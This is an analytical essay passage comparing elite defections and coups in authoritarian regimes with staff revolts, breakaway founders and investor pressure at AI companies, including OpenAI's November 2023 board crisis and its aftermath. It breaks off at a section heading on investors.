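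In Burkina Faso, politicians who defected from the ruling party built a party that could replace the president, though their leaving did not bring him down. President Blaise Compaoré, in power since 1987, wanted to lift the limit on his terms of office. In January 2014 several leading members of his party, including the former prime minister Roch Marc Christian Kaboré, quit and founded a rival party. Compaoré stayed in power for nine more months. On 30 October, the day parliament was due to vote on the change, crowds set fire to the parliament building. He fled the next day and the army took charge. Kaboré won the presidential election in 2015 and governed until the army overthrew him in 2022.

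Tunisia's army had mostly stayed out of domestic repression, and President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali had not filled it with relatives or members of his own group. The army sided with the protesters in January 2011, while trade unions organised strikes, and Ben Ali fled. The democracy that followed lasted until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021.

Egypt's generals also abandoned their president, Hosni Mubarak, but they took power themselves. They allowed an election, then overthrew the winner, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. Albrecht and Koehler find in *Revolutions and the Military* that coups after mass uprisings typically aim to preserve the authoritarian system. Generals with that aim could give up Mubarak more easily than any other part of the system.

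Far more soldiers deserted in Syria than in Tunisia, yet Bashar al-Assad survived the uprising. His family had given the most sensitive military posts to relatives and fellow members of the Alawite minority. Springborg, in *Arab Militaries*, describes the army as largely loyal despite widespread defections. Silverman (2012) adds that soldiers left slowly and in small numbers, unlike the rapid, large-scale defections in Libya. Syria and Libya both fell into civil war. Many Syrian deserters joined armed groups that never united, and the war killed hundreds of thousands of people before rebels drove Assad out in December 2024.

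### What follows a fallen leader

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

The odds of democracy depend on the kind of regime that fell. In Geddes's earlier data, 31% of transitions from military rule produced stable democracies, compared with 16% of transitions from personal rule. About half of the personal regimes gave way to a new autocracy. In *Portents of Pluralism*, Brownlee found that autocracies with seriously contested elections were not especially likely to lose power, but that democracy was more likely to follow when they did. Opposition parties in such countries have already run for office, which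 probably helps.

A company can replace its chief executive and still have the same investors, contracts and competitors. So anyone who wants the company to behave differently should judge a defection by what the next chief executive does.

### Missing failures and late defections

Historians know much more about mutinies that brought down a government than about mutinies that failed within hours. Stephan and Chenoweth say the major limitation of their study is that it leaves out movements that were crushed early. Chin and colleagues use a list with nearly three times as many nonviolent uprisings, many of them little-known failures.

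Missing failures do not always distort the estimated effect of defection. Suppose that soldiers defected in 40 campaigns, of which 20 succeeded, and stayed loyal in 100, of which 20 succeeded. The odds of success are 1 to 1 with defection and 1 to 4 without it, so defection multiplies them by 4. If historians know of only half the failures in each group, the success rate with defection appears to be 67% instead of 50%, but the multiplier is still 4. If they have missed 16 of the 20 failed campaigns with defection and no other failures, the multiplier appears to be 20.

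That kind of distortion is plausible because a government can hide a failed mutiny inside a barracks more easily than a failed demonstration in a capital. Companies can hide failures too. When an engineer refuses a task and a manager quietly gives it to someone else, no outsider hears about it.

The other weakness is that insiders may leave because the regime is already falling. *Authoritarian Breakdown* (Geddes 2004) argues that ruling-party politicians desert when they can see that the party will soon lose power. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (Nepstad 2013) likewise proposes that soldiers' decisions depend heavily on whether they receive benefits from the regime and whether they think it is fragile. Late desertions can hasten a collapse but do not start it. Stephan and Chenoweth code defection only as yes or no, so their data cannot separate late desertions from early ones,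 and they say that their design cannot establish causes.

A blunder can also cause both the defections and the ruler's fall. Marcos, for example, called the 1986 election early, expecting to win it. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) attributes more than two thirds of democratisations since 1800 to mistakes rulers made while trying to prevent democracy.

Better dates would help with both problems. In *Beyond Elite Dissent*, del Río follows the careers of 30,018 deputies and ministers in 24 electoral autocracies and records when and how they joined the opposition. The equivalent for AI companies would be a dated record of resignations and refusals, including unsuccessful ones, that also notes how the company was doing at the time. Departures from a company that is running out of money are weak evidence about whether departures can stop a healthy one.

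### Six conditions

The table lists six conditions drawn from these findings. They are hypotheses, because they come from a small number of famous cases, and a fair test would score them before the outcome is known. A defection can probably change an outcome without meeting all six. Tunisia's protesters, for instance, had no successor like Aquino waiting to take power.

| Condition | Present if | What would count in an AI company |
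|---|---|---|
| The defectors' function | A particular decision cannot go ahead without their work | Staff who run training or the computing clusters refuse to start a run |
| Number and timing | Enough of them act together, before the decision takes effect, to stop the work | Those who remain cannot keep the run going |
| Replaceability | Replacing them would cost the leader more than giving way | The run stays stalled despite hiring and reassignment |
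| An organised ally outside | An existing organisation uses its money, members or legal powers to support their demand | A regulator, union, major customer or investor acts on the demand |
| A workable alternative | A successor or plan is ready, and the people needed to carry it out accept it | Staff agree to work under a named successor or a written policy |
| The leader's ability to punish or buy off | The defectors hold out after the leader's best threat and best offer | Most persist despite dismissals or offers of shares and promotion |

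The staff who run training and operate the computing clusters correspond to the army. A training run can continue after the resignation of a safety researcher, who may understand the dangers better than they do. A military contract may instead depend on a particular engineering team, and a release may depend on someone signing the safety report. Removing a chief executive is more like a palace coup than a mutiny, because it needs only a majority of the board.

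The number of defections needed to change an outcome depends on how many spare people the company has. If a run needs 30 specialists, a company that employs 40 can lose ten and carry on, but the eleventh departure stops the run. Eleven resignations spread over two years probably wouldn't stop it, because the company could hire replacements in between.

How long a stoppage lasts depends on how easily the defectors can be replaced. Nussio and Ugarriza, who study desertion, contrast Syria, whose army found suitable replacements, with Afghanistan during the Soviet invasion, where the replacements were ill-equipped to fight in the mountains. If each week of delay costs a company $50 million and meeting the defectors' demand would cost $300 million, its leaders have a financial reason to concede when replacing the defectors would take more than six weeks. Automation could make replacing them much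 faster.

An outside ally has to do more than sympathise. The archbishop of Manila could put a crowd between the rebels and the marines, which a favourable newspaper article could not have done. A rival AI company that offers jobs to everyone who leaves can help them oppose their employer, but it can't help them oppose the race among AI companies, because it is competing in that race too.

The workable alternative that defectors need also depends on what they want to change. A new chief executive or a stricter testing policy may be enough to change one company. To slow the race, the alternative has to cover the main competitors and include a way to check that they comply, which no single company's staff can supply alone.

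The last condition depends on what the leader concedes to bring the defectors back. More shares would buy them off, but cancelling the training run they objected to would give them the outcome they wanted.

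## The attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

Dictators lose power to their own associates far more often than to the public. Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins and foreign armies removed the rest. According to McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, roughly two thirds of all dictators in Svolik's data lost office unconstitutionally, so insiders removed a little under half of the total.

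To remove a leader, insiders need a way to act together. Frantz and Ezrow (2011) argue in *The Politics of Dictatorship* that military rulers are the easiest to unseat, because the officers around them already belong to an organisation and control weapons. Personal rulers are the hardest, because they pick their supporters one by one and keep them competing for favour. By this standard, a company's directors are well placed to remove a chief executive, because they meet regularly and can do it by majority vote. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman this way on Friday 17 November 2023, but by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back.

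### Coups as coordination games

About half of all coups fail. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines why, drawing on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said they had looked for the side likely to win, both for their own sake and for their soldiers', and that their political beliefs had mattered little. Earlier writers had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

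Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do and so has to guess what that will be. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* identifies the game as the "battle of the sexes", in which two players prefer different outcomes but both would rather agree than clash. For example, officer A might prefer the plotters and officer B the government.

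| | B backs the plotters | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the plotters** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
| **A backs the government** | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

Suppose B thinks A will back the plotters with probability *p*. B's expected payoff is 2*p* from joining them and 3(1 − *p*) from resisting, so B joins if *p* is above 0.6. An officer who dislikes the coup will still support it once it looks likely enough to succeed.

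Coup plotters should therefore use their first broadcast to announce that they have already won, rather than to air their grievances. It also helps if a well-known general makes the announcement. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that people assume a general would show his face only if he expected to succeed. The Turkish plotters of 2016 had a newsreader read out an anonymous statement, and President Erdoğan responded on a rival channel by video call from a mobile phone.

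The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though the plotters, eight senior officials including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, seemed to have everything they needed. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow, but they did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the parliament and called for resistance, and the evening news showed him doing it. The plotters held a press conference, where their nominal leader's hands shook.

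*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises Singh's account of how Yeltsin's side, despite having much less force, persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. This was partly untrue, but the plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, called off the attack on the parliament and gave up within three days.

Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing belief and loyalty. When junior officers seized central Tokyo in 1936, some generals were inclined to support them until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to crush the revolt. Officers regarded the emperor as divine, so after his order nobody expected anyone else to join the revolt. People predict what others will do partly from what they know of their beliefs. That matters for OpenAI too, because many employees admired Altman and knew their colleagues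 did.

### The case against Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control and owed its duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote, and even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not. In sworn testimony in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described the attempt to remove Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but doing so was not feasible until several departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

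Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it to them as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to Reuters, Sutskever later testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

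The directors had complaints of their own. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told them a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contested changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. They were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Murati later testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she believed his statement was untrue (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

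Some of this evidence was weak. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several of Murati's stories with the people involved, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company published a summary but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. But the breakdown in trust was partly related to safety, because the directors distrusted what Altman had told them about safety reviews. WilmerHale also found that the directors had not expected the dismissal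 to destabilise the company.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Altman was in Las Vegas for a motor race when Sutskever told him over a video call that he was fired. According to Lopatto (2026), who reported live from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman recalled warning the directors that announcing the firing in a blog post would cause chaos, and they said it was too late to stop. In the post, the board said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", gave no examples, and named Murati interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed.

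On Saturday the chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal was unrelated to malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission, but Sutskever, who was present, disagreed.

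That weekend the board also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that Toner was the most supportive director. According to Lopatto's report, Toner told the court that making Dario Amodei chief executive had been "worth considering among our set of difficult options". The talks were very brief. Sutskever remembered that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles but did not know what they were.

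Murati meanwhile tried to bring Altman back. On Sunday evening the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team.

On Monday employees published a letter to the board saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone, unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Murati signed first, according to the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). About 500 people had signed when the letter appeared, and eventually more than 700 of about 770 employees did, a figure that 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) repeats. Sutskever also signed and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

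Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replaced the other directors. Altman had to accept an investigation and return without his board seat, which he regained when the investigation ended in March 2024.

### Why the board could not hold its position

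The directors kept their legal authority throughout. Three of the four who had voted against Altman had not publicly changed sides, and they could have refused to resign. But nobody expected them to win. They had not told investors or most executives beforehand, so no respected figure was ready to say that the company would carry on without Altman.

Murati was the obvious person to say it, because she was running the company and had supplied much of the evidence. Most employees did not know she had supplied it. Toner testified that Murati had shown no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had influenced its decision. AIChief's *Mira Murati’s Deposition* quotes Toner as saying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati says she acted to keep the company from falling apart. Both accounts can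 be true in a coordination game, because the company would fall apart if enough people expected it to.

Altman's supporters, by contrast, were easy to see. Employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, and Altman reposted many of the posts with a heart. Staff could see who was on his side and knew that everyone else could see it too. The directors, like the plotters in Turkey, relied on a written statement and hardly appeared in public.

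Investors had no vote but could make Altman's victory more likely and more rewarding. Fortune (2023) described reports that Nadella immediately began planning Altman's reinstatement and used Microsoft's money and computing power as leverage. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, so a new team at Microsoft could have continued the same work. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly attacked the directors' judgement. Thrive Capital, another investor, was due to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation in a sale earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

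Invented payoffs show how much the job offer could matter. Suppose an employee who backs Altman gets 10 if most colleagues do the same, because Altman returns and the share sale goes ahead, but 0 if most accept the board. An employee who accepts the board gets 6 if most colleagues do too, and only 1 if they don't. With *p* as the chance that most back Altman, the employee backs him when

10*p* > *p* + 6(1 − *p*)

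which means when *p* is above 0.4. Microsoft's offer replaces the 0 with, say, 5, since an employee who picks the losing side can still move to a well-paid job. The left-hand side becomes 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*), and the employee now needs *p* to be only above 0.1.

Employees also stood to lose far less by signing than by resigning, because signers said only that they might leave. *K*, the loss that does not depend on how many others act, was close to zero for signing, and Microsoft's offer had reduced it for resigning.

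The staff met all six conditions for a defection to change an outcome. OpenAI could not run without them, more than nine in ten acted within days, and the board could not have replaced them. They had an outside ally in Microsoft and a successor ready in Altman, and the directors could offer nothing that would split them. The episode illustrates the conditions well but is a poor test of them, because everyone already knows how it ended.

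### Loyalty, money and missing reasons

A simpler explanation is that most employees wanted Altman back because they thought he was good at the job. He had raised the money and hired many of them, and ChatGPT had made the company famous within a year. Three researchers resigned on Friday night, two days before Microsoft's offer, so the offer cannot explain their decision.

But the signatures are poor evidence of how many people felt this way. Sutskever had concluded that Altman should go, and Murati had serious doubts about his leadership, yet both signed. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever later testified he had signed to save the company. In the invented example, an employee who distrusts Altman might value the winning outcome at 7 instead of 10. With Microsoft's offer available, that employee would still sign once *p* rose above about 0.14. A much less loyal staff could therefore have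 produced nearly as many signatures.

Some signatures may also reflect pressure. Toner said in a May 2024 interview (Fortune, 2024) that employees had been afraid to oppose Altman and had been told that the only two options were his immediate return or the destruction of the company. Some employees later told reporters that they had not wanted to work for Microsoft and had felt pushed to sign. Toner has an obvious interest in this explanation, and no one polled the staff privately. Still, Kuran would expect people to hide their doubts when a public list of signatures is growing by the hour.

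Money and loyalty are hard to separate here because both gave employees a reason to sign the letter. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his shares that weekend, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. It would be useful to compare employees who had shares to sell with recent recruits who had none. But over 90% of employees signed, so the two groups' signing rates cannot have differed by much unless one group was very small.

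The board's silence also weakened its position. The signers complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations. Nadella testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about the reasons and called the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster*. If the directors had published specific examples on Friday, with Murati and Sutskever standing behind them, employees might have hesitated long enough to learn which colleagues also had doubts. Altman's allies would then have attacked the second-hand evidence, and the share sale would still have been at risk. An explanation would have improved the board's chances, but might not have been enough without a successor the staff accepted.

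### A revolt to slow development

OpenAI's employees forced a board with full legal authority to reverse its decision within five days. They succeeded because they acted together and had other jobs to go to. This is strong evidence that staff can decide who runs a frontier AI company, but much weaker evidence about whether they could or would stop one from building more powerful models.

In November 2023 the staff were defending the value of their shares and the work they were already doing. A demand to pause training would threaten both. It would also be harder to find another employer willing to hire 700 people who refused to build the next model. On the same invented scale, suppose joining a strike for a pause is worth 5 if most colleagues join, since a clear conscience makes up for some of the lost share value, and 0 if most don't. Staying at work is worth 4 if most others strike and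 6 if most don't. An employee would then join only if *p* were above about 0.86, compared with 0.1 for backing Altman.

The threat would not have slowed the race even if the staff had carried it out. Most of them would have kept building frontier models at Microsoft, with the same computing power and much of the same technology. The abandoned merger with Anthropic might have affected the race more, because it would have combined two of the leading competitors. But the directors proposed it, not the staff, and it could have worked only if the staff had been willing to stay.

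## Founders who start rivals and investors who withdraw support

Most people who leave an organisation take none of its money or staff with them. A politician with a loyal following, or a scientist whom investors trust, can take some of both and compete with it. Reuter and Szakonyi linked defection to having a personal following or business connections, and the founders of AI companies often have both. Investors can also put pressure on an AI company without doing any of its work, because it may need more of their money.

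### Splits in ruling parties

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed for more than half a century when a small group of its members formed the Democratic Current in 1986. By custom, the outgoing president alone picked the party's next presidential candidate. The group wanted an open contest and opposed the austerity that followed the 1982 debt crisis. Its leading figure was Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former state governor and the son of a much-loved president. The weak economy probably gave them a platform, as *Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties* would predict.

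The Democratic Current nominated Cárdenas in July 1987, a year before the election. Xeihuantzi López explains in *De legitimidad y de alianzas* that the Current formed its main alliances while still inside the PRI. In October the president chose Carlos Salinas as the PRI's candidate. A small registered party then put Cárdenas on the ballot, since he could hardly have founded his own party in time.

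Cárdenas won 31% of the vote to Salinas's roughly half in the official count, but the reporting of results broke down on election night, and Cárdenas's followers accused the PRI of stealing the election. Pick and Butler think the dissidents may be why the PRI only just won. The alliance soon split. One of its four parties went back to working with the PRI, and the others failed to cooperate in several state elections and lost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cracks in Mexico Opposition Threaten to Derail Cardenas*. That November, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1989) described Salinas as apparently firmly in charge, with the PRI running all but one state.

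Kenya's ruling party split in 2002, and this time the defectors won. President Daniel arap Moi could not run again and chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta as the party's candidate. Several senior figures, including Raila Odinga, left in protest and joined the existing opposition in backing Mwai Kibaki. Kibaki beat Kenyatta by 62% to 31%. Moi had won in 1992 and 1997 with only about 36% and 40% of the vote because his opponents ran against each other. Mexico's opposition was also divided in 1988. The conservative candidate took about 17%, so he and Cárdenas together had nearly as many votes as Salinas even in the official count.

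The number of colleagues a defector brings along also matters. *Party Splits* summarises research on more than 200 splits in 25 European countries, which found that each side's share of the vote was related to its membership and to the number of legislators who had left. *Elite Rupture Institutionalized*, a 2026 conference paper on dictatorships since 1945, finds that breakaway parties weaken the ruling party and make it easier for the opposition to coordinate.

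A breakaway AI company also needs followers, and it needs computing power much as a breakaway candidate needs a place on the ballot. But it does not need to unite with the original company's other opponents, because several AI companies can grow at once, whereas only one candidate can become president. A breakaway company can therefore be very successful while the original company carries on much as before.

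The Mexican split had its largest effect years later. Cárdenas's supporters founded a lasting party, and the disputed election led to new electoral rules that strengthened the opposition. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house of Congress in 1997 and lost the presidency to the conservatives in 2000. The new rules, which applied to every party, probably hurt the PRI more than Cárdenas's own campaigns did.

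### The breakaway AI companies

Wright recounts that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders were neglecting safety to capture market share. They took scarce skills with them. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time. Large supplies of computing power came later through Google and Amazon, which agreed in 2023 to invest billions. Both compete with OpenAI's partner Microsoft, which illustrates why outside companies often have a reason to finance a split.

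| Company | Who broke away | Early funding | What happened to the founding group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | Seven OpenAI employees | $124 million in 2021 | The seven founders share control in 2026 |
| xAI, 2023 | Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI | $6 billion in May 2024 | At least six of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by February 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, with two partners | About $3 billion by April 2025 | One partner left for Meta in 2025 |
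| Thinking Machines, 2025 | Mira Murati and other former OpenAI staff | $2 billion in 2025 | One co-founder left for Meta, and two returned to OpenAI in January 2026 |

Breakaway companies can split too. The co-founders who went back to OpenAI resemble the small party that went back to the PRI. xAI lost half its founders, for various reasons. Kyle Kosic joined OpenAI, Greg Yang was ill, and Igor Babuschkin started an investment firm intended to back AI safety research and other work. xAI kept competing, and in February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

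Of the breakaway companies, Safe Superintelligence comes closest to reducing the pressure to hurry. Sutskever said at the outset that the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it has no product launches to rush. But it is working towards the same goal as its rivals, and rivals that cannot see its progress may hurry in case it is ahead.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

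DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, although Facebook's offer would have paid them twice as much. According to Garrison Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, they did not think Mark Zuckerberg shared their ethical concerns. Google promised that armies would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any human-level AI it built. The board met once, in 2015. Lovely quotes a New York Times report that the founders grew increasingly worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away in 2017. Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

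This looks like bargaining in Gehlbach's model, except that the founders wanted control of the technology and got money instead. They also did not hold out against the leader's best offer, which is a condition for defection. The offer probably cost Google little compared with losing one of the world's best AI laboratories. The report does not show what else Google offered, or how much the raises influenced the founders compared with other benefits, such as access to Google's computers.

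If they had left, the race would have gained another competitor, though perhaps a careful one. Because they stayed, they depended on Google to keep its promises. In early 2025 Google dropped the part of its AI policy that ruled out applications likely to cause harm. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, defended the change by citing geopolitical uncertainty. An independent DeepMind would have needed outside money, so it might have come under the same pressure.

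### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left its board in 2018 after a dispute over control. In 2024 he sued, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of secretly abandoning the non-profit mission. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and order $150 billion in damages, which would go to a charitable trust.

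On 18 May 2026 a jury took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to DW, the verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. A related claim against Microsoft also failed. Because the jury ruled on timing, it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that the case also left open whether donors to a non-profit AI laboratory can challenge its conversion into a business.

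Musk asked for the damages to go to charity, which made it less likely that he was suing for the money. But he also owned a competitor, which would have gained if OpenAI had struggled to raise capital. The Next Web judged that a victory for Musk could have had that effect. A victory could also have cast doubt on the safety conditions that California's attorney general had obtained when approving OpenAI's conversion in October 2025. The lawsuit might therefore have both slowed OpenAI and loosened the legal limits on it.

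xAI brought a separate case over Xuechen Li, an engineer it accused of taking trade secrets. A judge dismissed it in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal them, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This was a dispute between competitors about staff and secrets, and a ruling for xAI would have done nothing to slow the race.

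### Did the splits slow anyone down?

If AI companies behave like ruling parties, a founder's departure may change who leads but will not end the competition, and in a market it also adds a competitor. This fits the record so far, since OpenAI still released ChatGPT less than two years after Anthropic's founders left.

The breakaway may even have brought that release forward. Anthropic trained a version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI's leaders heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot and hurried to release their own that November. Holding Claude back did little to prevent a race because OpenAI was reacting to what it thought Anthropic might do.

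One episode cannot show that AI would have developed more slowly without Anthropic. Google had the knowledge to build similar chatbots, and ChatGPT's success would have attracted other competitors anyway. The prediction that the race would continue is also easy to confirm. A more useful prediction is that companies spend less time testing their models when a rival is close behind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some people who tested models for OpenAI had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and its sources blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. Even if competition was the main cause, Anthropic was only one of several competitors.

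### The "race to the top"

Amodei answers that a careful leading company can raise standards throughout the industry, which he calls a race to the top. He defended the idea in October 2026 in a public exchange with the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, writing that the strategy works far better when the company practising it is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

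Calvin had listed nine things that were hard to reconcile with it. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, whatever competitors did. Amodei called the spending ordinary business, said the safety policy needed flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He listed decisions that had hurt Anthropic, including supporting California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, adopting strong safeguards against biological weapons, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions hurt Anthropic a good deal, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

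A careful company can influence its rivals by competing for staff. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Amodei expects a company that hears the same reason five times to get "really sick of it". His request addresses a weakness of exit in Hirschman's theory, that managers see someone leave without learning why. But the request will make a rival safer only if recruits mention safety and the rival can't win them back with more money.

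The clearest sign that rivals have followed Anthropic is their written safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published rules that tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published its preparedness framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. But the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. Even the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

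Rival companies can also lower their safety standards together. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic, a breakaway founded on safety, later loosened its rules too when it dropped its own commitment.

A careful rival's example makes the leading company safer only if it improves the leader's testing enough to make up for the time lost to competition. Suppose the leader is a year ahead and spends six months testing each model. If a careful rival then appears two months behind, the leader can test for only two months without losing its lead. Even if the rival's example makes each month of testing twice as useful, the leader does the equivalent of only four months of its earlier testing. Testing would have to become more than three times as useful for the leader to be safer than before. CA23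 predicts that Anthropic itself will have a lead of less than a month to use for safety research. A leader with only one month to spare would need testing to become more than six times as useful. This calculation leaves out the benefit of having the more careful company end up in front, which Anthropic's supporters care about most.

Laws avoid this problem because they can bind every competitor, as the electoral rules did in Mexico. SB 53 is therefore better evidence for the race to the top than any of Anthropic's voluntary policies. But a company founded out of distrust of a competitor may find it hard to reach agreements with it. This is the main worry in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), which Shaya Zarkesh published about three months after leaving Anthropic. Zarkesh credits the company with important precedents in safety and transparency, but thinks it has sped up the race overall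 by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and producing models whose outputs Chinese developers can learn from.

Like Jeff Wu, another former employee, Zarkesh thinks Anthropic needs its competitors to look untrustworthy to justify staying ahead. Anyone who starts to trust OpenAI more must find Anthropic's speed harder to defend. Anthropic would then have a motive for bias, but the argument does not show that its distrust is mistaken. On the evidence so far, Anthropic has changed its competitors' written policies more than their speed.

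### South Africa's lenders in 1985

Business elites can weaken a government by refusing to finance it. In mid-1985, South Africa's white-minority government faced an uprising in the black townships and declared a state of emergency. The government and the country's banks and companies had borrowed heavily abroad, much of it in short-term loans that lenders normally renewed. At the end of July, Chase Manhattan, a large American bank, stopped renewing them. Others followed, especially after President P. W. Botha offered none of the reforms foreign governments had expected in an August speech. The currency collapsed, the government closed the financial markets for several days, and on 1 September it suspended repayment of about $14 billion.

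Banks move quickly in such a crisis because each fears being last. If the country could raise only $5 billion at short notice, and banks refused to renew loans worth more than that, the remaining banks would have to wait for their money. A bank that expects the others to leave should therefore leave first, even if it believes the country can pay its debts eventually.

The crisis pushed part of the domestic business elite to act. Within two weeks, executives led by the chairman of Anglo American, the country's largest company, flew to Zambia to meet leaders of the banned African National Congress (ANC). Over the following years, repaying foreign debt used up money the economy needed to grow.

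But apartheid did not end quickly. The government extended the emergency to the whole country in 1986, and legalised the ANC only in 1990. By then the end of the Cold War had weakened the government's claim to be fighting communism, and it had endured years of strikes, protests and trade sanctions. The banks had also agreed to let it repay the suspended debt gradually. Their refusal to renew loans made apartheid harder to maintain, but the uprising had helped to frighten them into refusing, so nobody can neatly separate the effects of the two.

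Campaigners also persuaded universities and pension funds to sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan later found that the campaign had little discernible effect on the companies' share prices. When investors sell shares, the buyers replace them, but a lender who refuses to renew a loan takes money away from the borrower.

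### Investors in AI companies

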